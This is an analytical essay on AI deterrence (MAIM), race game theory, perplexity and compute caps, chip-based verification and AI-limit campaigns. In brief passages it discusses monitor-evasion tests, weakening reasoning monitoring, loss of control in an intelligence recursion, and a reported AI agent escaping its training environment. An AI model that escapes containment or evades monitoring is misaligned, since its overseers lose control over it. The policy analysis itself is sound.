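The most ambitious attempt to apply deterrence to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplied data for training AI models. All three wanted the United States to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, stay competitive with other countries, and deter any country from trying to dominate the rest through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

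Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument for deterrence on the danger that one country's superintelligence would pose to its rivals. A country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could respond to them, perhaps including a missile defence good enough to free it from the threat of nuclear retaliation. They compare its advantage to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become one that nobody could close. The country might also lose control of the AI, since people would barely be supervising it. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they would have good reason to stop the project before it finished.

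They could start by secretly interfering with the training of a model. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and eventually bomb them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists the power supply as a possible target, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the supply chain for AI chips. The argument is that if every state expects such attacks, none will bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

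To keep the stand-off stable, they also proposed that governments tell one another which activities they would sabotage and how far they would go, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They said governments should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. In their view, governments should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation, and should let rivals check what a data centre is doing, perhaps with AI inspectors that would not reveal trade secrets.

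Under MAIM, a state acts first to stop its rival from gaining a capability, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The timing is similar, but Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

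MAIM also reverses RAND's advice to make nuclear forces hard to destroy. An AI project is valuable to its owner, like the cities that the ABM Treaty left exposed, and threatening to a rival, like the missiles that the treaty let each side protect. Leaving the project exposed gives the rival a hostage but also a reason to strike early. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, "not the institutionalization of such strikes".

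### Would a rival see it coming?

Wohlstetter described six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear. A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project also faces several. It has to find the project, recognise when it becomes intolerable, and disable it for long enough to matter, all without starting a war.

The largest data centres should be fairly easy to find, because they are enormous and give off a lot of heat. But a satellite photograph does not show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this lack of visibility his main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles,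 and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

Spies could supply some of the missing information, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They also argue, rightly, that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. But false alarms are more dangerous when governments have promised to act on them. Suppose a government's analysts have a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly concluding that a rival has started a recursion. Over three years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 52 per cent. If two governments are watching each other, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is about 77 per cent.

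AI can itself cause false alarms. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The headline overstates the evidence, because preparing to intercept a ship is still some way from war. But a claim about what software is doing inside a Chinese data centre would be much harder to check than one about a ship's cargo, which someone could inspect.

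The point at which a project becomes intolerable is also hard to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the intelligence recursion as a red line, which they defined as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from research that people do with AI's help. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of such a cycle had arguably begun, because AI agents already had a crucial role in AI engineering. No obvious line separates an AI that writes most of the code from one that runs the whole laboratory. Another critic, David Abecassis, feared that a recursion could happen within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that states could commit to an earlier red line if that time proved too short.

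They also argued that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas two governments could watch the same AI project and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. The allied players in the Berlin games had this trouble even with stages they had agreed on in advance.

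### What would sabotage achieve?

If a government does see the project in time and decides to act, Hendrycks and Khoja think it could do serious damage, since data centres are hard to put underground and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, had doubted in an earlier essay that the threat was believable. Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. Wrecking a data centre would not destroy a model if its owner kept a copy elsewhere, though the owner would still need chips to run it.

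The RAND researchers also questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state that goes ahead and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose a project costs 10, superintelligence is worth 100 to the state that gets it first, and sabotage works with probability $p$. The expected gain from trying is

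$$100(1-p)-10,$$

which is positive unless sabotage works at least 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that successful sabotage also costs the victim a further 50, because it destroys data centres that the rest of the economy uses. The expected gain becomes $100(1-p)-10-50p$, and anything above 60 per cent is enough to deter. MAIM therefore needs sabotage that either works almost every time or does a lot of damage, and the more damage it does, the more it looks like war.

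*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium. This is not always true. If sabotage in the first version of the example works 95 per cent of the time, and the rival would rather use it than lose the race, the state does best to hold back and neither side gains by changing its plan. But if superintelligence is worth 1,000 instead of 100, sabotage has to work 99 per cent of the time for holding back to remain the best choice. This is a problem for MAIM, because the case for it starts from the claim that superintelligence is enormously valuable.

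Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state determined to race would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn what it intended and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what these steps are, but war is an obvious candidate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that carefully designed deterrence might help, but warns that MAIM becomes unstable if covert sabotage stops working. Rivals would then have to choose between attacking openly and doing nothing.

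Even limited sabotage may be hard to tell from the start of a war, because a state planning an invasion might also begin by disabling its enemy's computers and power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked, since anonymous sabotage can disable a project just as well. But they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, which is difficult to do anonymously. The victim might blame the wrong country or expect missiles to follow. In 1961 American intelligence agencies worried that Soviet leaders would mistake a single nuclear strike for the start of a general attack. A covert cyberattack is much less alarming than a nuclear strike, so the danger of such a mistake is greatest with more violent sabotage.

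Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, and would be worse without agreed limits on sabotage. They give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. This is a good defence of talking to rivals about red lines, but a weaker one of promising to attack when they cross one.

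### Riding out the transition

Some of the RAND critics have since proposed protecting AI projects instead of threatening them. Under what Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch foreign programmes closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would disperse and harden its data centres and prepare society for dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, along with developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to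 slow it down.

Both proposals return to Wohlstetter's principle that an enemy has little to gain from attacking something that will survive. They make most sense if AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, and no single moment gives one country complete dominance. But if AI can improve itself very quickly, the same protection would cover the project other countries feared most. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden and heavily defended race would cause panic. Protecting a data centre also does not stop its owner from losing control of the AI inside, although Mazarr's programme includes better methods of control. MAIM has a similar gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judges mutual threats of sabotage likely to be safer than an international arms race, but warns that countries could still build AI with dangerous aims.

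The choice between these strategies depends heavily on how fast AI will improve and how much an early lead will be worth. Experts disagree even about the narrower question of whether AI would upset the nuclear balance. Some fear that it could find submarines and mobile missiles, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to do this. Lawfare points out that new weapons have usually spread quickly to countries able to build them, and expects AI to spread even faster, so the race may never produce a lasting winner. But governments act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick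 to attack in a crisis, as in Schelling's story of the burglar.

### A model of the race

People who want their country to race often reason as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and criticise, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. These payoffs do not separately show the danger that AI might ruin both countries. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) uses a formal model to argue that even a large danger of this kind would not hold them back.

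In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AI works as intended, and the state that deployed it first wins a prize worth $V$. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe in which each state loses $D$. More time spent on safety research raises $\pi$, but at a slowing rate. By Tan's formula, reaching 90 per cent takes about 22 times as long as reaching 10 per cent.

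For comparison, Tan applies the same reasoning to a nuclear first strike. Here $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's forces before they can retaliate, and $D$ is the damage from retaliation. If the state waits, peace continues and it gets zero. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Suppose a strike does the attacker 10 units of harm, and retaliation, which follows only if the strike fails, does another 1,000. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 122 or so to justify attacking. If the enemy protects its forces and the chance falls to 10 per cent, that threshold rises to 9,100. More destructive retaliation raises it too.

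Tan finds no such brake in the AI race, because waiting does not keep a state safe. If it holds back, the other state deploys instead, with the same chance of catastrophe. The expected loss of $(1-\pi)D$ is then the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves

$$V^*=\frac{I}{\pi}.$$

With the same numbers, a state should deploy once the prize is worth about 11 if the AI has a 90 per cent chance of working as intended, or 100 if the chance is 10 per cent. Making the catastrophe a million times worse would not change either figure. In the 90 per cent case, each state rushes to deploy when the prize is worth between 11 and 122, although it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

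The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan defends it by pointing out that the race has already started and that a state which loses it will be too weak to retaliate. But suppose the rival would deploy only with probability $q$, and that otherwise nothing happens. The threshold is then

$$V^*=\frac{I+(1-q)(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

| Chance of success | Rival certain to deploy | Rival 50% likely to deploy | Rival certain to hold back |
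|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 67 | 122 |
| 10% | 100 | 4,600 | 9,100 |

When the rival is certain to hold back, the threshold is the same as in the nuclear case. Even a small chance that the rival will hold back can raise the threshold a great deal. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of working as intended, a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000. Nuclear deterrence would fail in the same way if a government were sure that its enemy was about to strike and that it would suffer the same losses whoever went first. Ellsberg's formula treated the chance of an enemy attack as a variable, while Tan in effect sets the chance that the rival will go ahead at zero for nuclear war and at 100 per cent for AI.

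Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is sure to race, but they find that assumption implausible and point out that a country can influence what its opponent does. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, lets both states choose whether to race, and restraint can last if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. A believable threat of sabotage might also make the rival less certain to deploy, though it would add a risk of war that Tan's model leaves out.

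Restraint is harder for a state that believes it is more careful than its rival. In the numerical example, suppose a state thinks its own AI is one percentage point less likely to cause a catastrophe than its rival's. If it is sure the rival will otherwise deploy, going first reduces its expected losses by 10. That equals the cost of deployment, so the state breaks even although the AI has no other value to it. Both states can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

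Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is to make a developer deposit a large sum, which it forfeits if it deploys AI without an independent safety certificate. To fully remove the incentive to rush, the sum would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each state. Tan admits nobody could pay this, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example with a 90 per cent chance of success, the loser would have to receive about 48 per cent of it. This would be hard to enforce, because the model assumes the winner becomes powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

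Tan also predicts that a serious AI accident short of global ruin would not slow the race unless it led governments to change these payoffs. Leaders would learn that the catastrophe could be worse than they had thought, but this makes no difference if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back, a higher estimate of $D$ raises the threshold for both states and gives each a reason to wait.

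## Limits on AI and the campaigns for them, 2023 to 2026

A government or company has more reason to hold back if it can count on its rivals to do the same, and an agreed limit is one way to assure it that they will. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed such a limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wanted laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

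A limit on weapons needs something to count, a way to check the count, a reason for each side to comply and a response to cheating. The two main agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s had all four.

| | Test ban, 1963 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | OpenAI's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Interceptors and their sites | How well a model predicts text |
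| How to check | Radioactive debris and other signals | Satellite photographs | Checker not named |
| Reason to comply | Less fallout, and fear that the other side would resume testing | Fear of the other side's defences | Cautious laboratories would not be left behind |
| Response to cheating | Withdraw on three months' notice and test again | Withdraw on six months' notice and build | Not stated |

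People seeking limits on AI are still arguing about what to count. Around 1960, the arms control delegates at Geneva could not agree on what to limit either, and American intelligence could not find a single operational Soviet missile site. But missile launchers were physical objects, and spy satellites soon allowed each side to count the other's.

### Computing power

Governments first regulated AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, which seemed the easiest quantity to measure. Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, on chips that very few companies can make. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and President Trump revoked the rule in January 2025. The European Union puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

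Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that such rules assume AI becomes more capable mainly through larger training runs, when companies were already improving their models by letting them reason for longer before answering. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year (a hypothetical rate), a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take about $1.1\times10^{25}$ in two years.

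By 2026 this was a practical problem, because a rule that covered only single training runs above $10^{26}$ operations would have missed some of the strongest models in the world. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in a single training run, and often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that his statement surprised people in research and policy.

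Another possibility is to limit how much computing a company spends on making AI more capable, whatever the size of each run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write the definition this would need. The definition has to work even when companies rename their projects to avoid it, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss dangerous work. They rejected the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they wanted companies to be free to spend computing power on safety and on giving outsiders access. Schelling's preference for simple limits on nuclear tests counts against this choice. Each exemption is sensible, but companies could argue about what it covers.

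### Listed capabilities

A limit could instead apply to what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers list in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. To test for that ability, a developer can ask novices to attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

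This is much closer to the actual danger than a count of arithmetic operations, but it is harder to measure. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without the model and 20 per cent succeed with it. A trial with 75 people in each group has only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting that doubling at the usual standard of statistical significance, so the developer would more likely than not report no clear effect. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability tests were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them.

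### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's yardstick was the idea of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

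A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity scores on 22 November, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. He wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in efficiency that a count of computing power misses.

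Comparing laboratories is harder. Suppose a model assigns a passage a probability of one in $2^{1000}$. If its software divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is $2^4$, or 16. If the software divides it into 200 tokens, the perplexity is $2^5$, or 32, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring the loss per character solves this part of the problem. The laboratories would also need a shared set of test data, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could assemble quite easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

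They were more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If the test contained a Z, the model would give it a probability of zero. Its perplexity would then be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would catch this trick at once, but catching subtler ones might require reading the company's training methods and data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It covers only pretraining. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, and can greatly increase its abilities while leaving the loss almost unchanged. Faisal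 (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also feared that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

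It is uncertain how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability at equal perplexity has grown about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would cut the speed of progress by roughly half at most, and probably by less, since a company that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

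A cap would also let companies discover better training methods and save them up. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then catch up very quickly once the cap ended, or if the company broke it. In a similar case, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap because it would gain time and could be improved later, though they would prefer one that also limited research on training methods.

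Kaplan's more complex alternative combines a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It describes the danger better but gives companies three measurements to dispute. The two laboratories are closer than Faisal's headline suggests. It has Anthropic saying that the limit "Won't Work", but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements alongside perplexity.

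They may be running out of time to settle the details. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In September, Pachocki had written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's main method of monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was becoming less reliable.

### Checking the other side

Pachocki suggested that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce limits, and Kaplan wanted outside auditors to work inside the laboratories. Auditors could answer many of the questions about gaming, but only where a laboratory let them in. They would also learn the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Eisenhower's science advisers worried similarly about inspectors at missile bases.

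One way to verify compliance without exposing secrets is to build the check into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could verify what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. If someone opened the seal, the device would disable itself. Countries that did not trust each other's designs could use two such processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock whenever their outputs differed.

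Most of the plan deals with ways to cheat. International staff would watch the factories, machines would need authorisation to make any other design, and a registry would track chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in 1,000. If a country had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

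$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

A country that wanted to train a forbidden model would need to tamper with many chips, so it would run a high risk of being caught. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a finished model, and sampling would catch that device one time in 1,000. Preventing such a theft would therefore depend almost entirely on the other layers of security.

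They think governments could set up a basic version fairly quickly, but it would have to be much more secure than existing commercial hardware. Engineers can check a chip's logic mathematically, but they know much less about proving that nobody can break a physical seal. The agreement would also have to cover powerful chips that companies had already bought without the extra processor. Even a perfect device would report only which computations had run. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous project needs fewer chips and is easier to hide among permitted ones.

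Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They measured neutrons from the warheads, and any trained expert could check the result. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

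Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control, alongside diplomats. Their argument is persuasive on the technical work, since diplomats are unlikely to invent the missing measurement, but weaker on how to reach an agreement. Better instruments narrowed the argument over underground tests in 1963, but the last dispute, over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, was mostly political.

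### Looking for an agreement

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan and found that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win wide support, but that some of it may be shallow or cynical. Governments can endorse a plan because they expect the other side to refuse it. Zaidi and Dafoe also warned that secrecy may do harm, that the public can push for cooperation while being badly informed, and that technical experts need political skill. Their warning about cynical support is relevant to a proposal like OpenAI's, which commits nobody to anything until laboratories agree on a number.

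Matthijs Maas was more hopeful about experts. In his 2019 article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, he drew on Adler's account of the ABM Treaty to argue that organised expert communities could help bring about arms control for AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. The 1960 group had the advantage of a fairly simple shared theory, that both sides' forces should survive an attack. AI experts have no theory as widely accepted. Some want to slow the whole field, others want to protect AI projects from sabotage, and the proposal known as MAIM would deliberately keep those projects vulnerable.

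The companies have changed their position. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. By June 2026, OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. American laboratories have also agreed to develop safety standards under an accord with the White House, which Altman mentions in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

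On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is a limit like those in the ABM Treaty, which set quantities. The disclosure part is closer to the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz recommend as a first step, which reduce danger by making each side's activities more visible. The hotline of 1963 was also worth having, though it did not limit any weapons. But governments could sign a declaration on human control without agreeing on what control means.

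### The campaigns

Campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development before most governments had an AI policy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for doing so.

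Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned that demand into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover systems already in use. Bans based on a list of capabilities usually have this problem, because a narrow list may miss a dangerous system and a broad one covers products that millions of people rely on. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to explain but not much easier to define, since AI already does part of that work at every leading laboratory.

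Some of the pressure came from inside the laboratories. Constantin reports that in July 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies had joined the calls that preceded Altman and Brockman's proposal. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to the risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

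On 8 October, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged other safety-minded staff to leave too. The nuclear record partly supports both leaving and staying. The science advisers who stayed helped stop missile defence under Eisenhower and Kennedy, but after 1967 they had to take their case to the public. Those who left could speak freely, but their knowledge went out of date. Someone who leaves an AI laboratory in 2026 probably loses touch much faster than a physicist did in 1969, because the most advanced models are kept inside the companies and change every few months.

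The campaigners did better in that November's midterm elections than their counterparts in the 1960s usually had. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates in both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. Strong legislation became much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

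Data centres, like the Spartan missile sites of 1969, bring a remote technology into people's neighbourhoods. People who oppose one because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills may vote the same way as people who fear extinction. Such alliances can break up once a law addresses the most common complaint, as the campaign against nuclear testing did after 1963. A law that lowered electricity bills and kept chatbots away from children could satisfy many voters in 2026 without limiting the most advanced AI.

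### Who supplies the definitions, and who pays

Knopf found that protest can force governments to negotiate but has little effect on the details, which for AI limits include the choice of measure. OpenAI proposed perplexity as the measure, and Anthropic answered with figures from tests of its own models. Outsiders such as Larsen and colleagues could criticise the idea but could not check the figures. The campaigners against nuclear tests in 1958 had their own measurement, because anyone in St Louis could collect baby teeth. Ivanov's estimate is the nearest equivalent for AI because it used models that anyone can download, but Ivanov cautioned that it might not hold for the companies' private models.

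The companies also fund much of the political campaigning over AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that when OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April, critics called them a cover for avoiding regulation.

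In *Strange Stability: Learning from Scientific Myths of the Nuclear Age*, Nathan Matias (2026) draws on Wilson's history of arms control to argue that "safety" and "alignment" now work as "stability" once did, as words that insiders can define to suit themselves. When famous scientists warn of disaster, Matias wants people to ask how they got their inside knowledge and who gains from the warning. Matias suspects that some of them are trying to recreate the job security of the military-industrial complex. Matias, who studies technology independently of the industry, acknowledges having an interest too, and argues that governments, universities and auditing firms should pay people steady salaries to test AI independently, as they do for medicines and cars.

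The suggestion about auditors is sound, and a good argument for it is that there is no one to check the perplexity figures. The suspicion of motives is a weaker argument. Matias repeats Wilson's story that Bethe and Garwin were secretly profiting from weapons contracts when they criticised missile defence, but Garwin's 1969 letter to the senators badly weakens the charge of secrecy. The harms are also not all speculative. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models because an AI agent had escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained.

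Wilson described what the arms controllers offered the weapons laboratories as "development without deployment". Asking whether a limit allows this is more useful than asking about motives. The ABM Treaty left research free. A cap on perplexity would go further, because it would stop a company from training a better model even for its own use. But a simple cap would still let every company look for better training methods, which Larsen and colleagues expect to accumulate until the limit ends.

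## How AI strategy is studied in 2026 and what it lacks

Seventy-five years after the Air Force asked RAND how to arrange its bomber bases, RAND is again studying a dangerous technology before the worst has happened, but it has much less to work with. In the 1950s the Air Force paid for RAND's work, showed the analysts its secret records and could act on their advice. Nobody who studies AI strategy in 2026 has all three advantages.

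RAND's AI work comes from a centre that chooses its own subjects. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run "hundreds" of simulations for officials, companies, academics and foreign partners, funded by RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. Unlike RAND in 1951, the centre doesn't have to please one powerful customer, but it also has no customer waiting for its results.

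Much of the rest comes from small institutes. One of the best known is the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, founded it after breaking with the company in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts, and METR measures what AI models can do. Governments mostly take part as partners. In the spring of 2025, for example, Canada's Privy Council Office and CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day exercise on AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary.

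| | Who pays | What it can see | Who can act on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND in the 1950s | The Air Force | Secret records of American forces, and intelligence forecasts of Soviet ones | The Air Force |
| RAND's AGI centre | RAND's own income and donors | Published evidence and the judgment of its players | No single customer |
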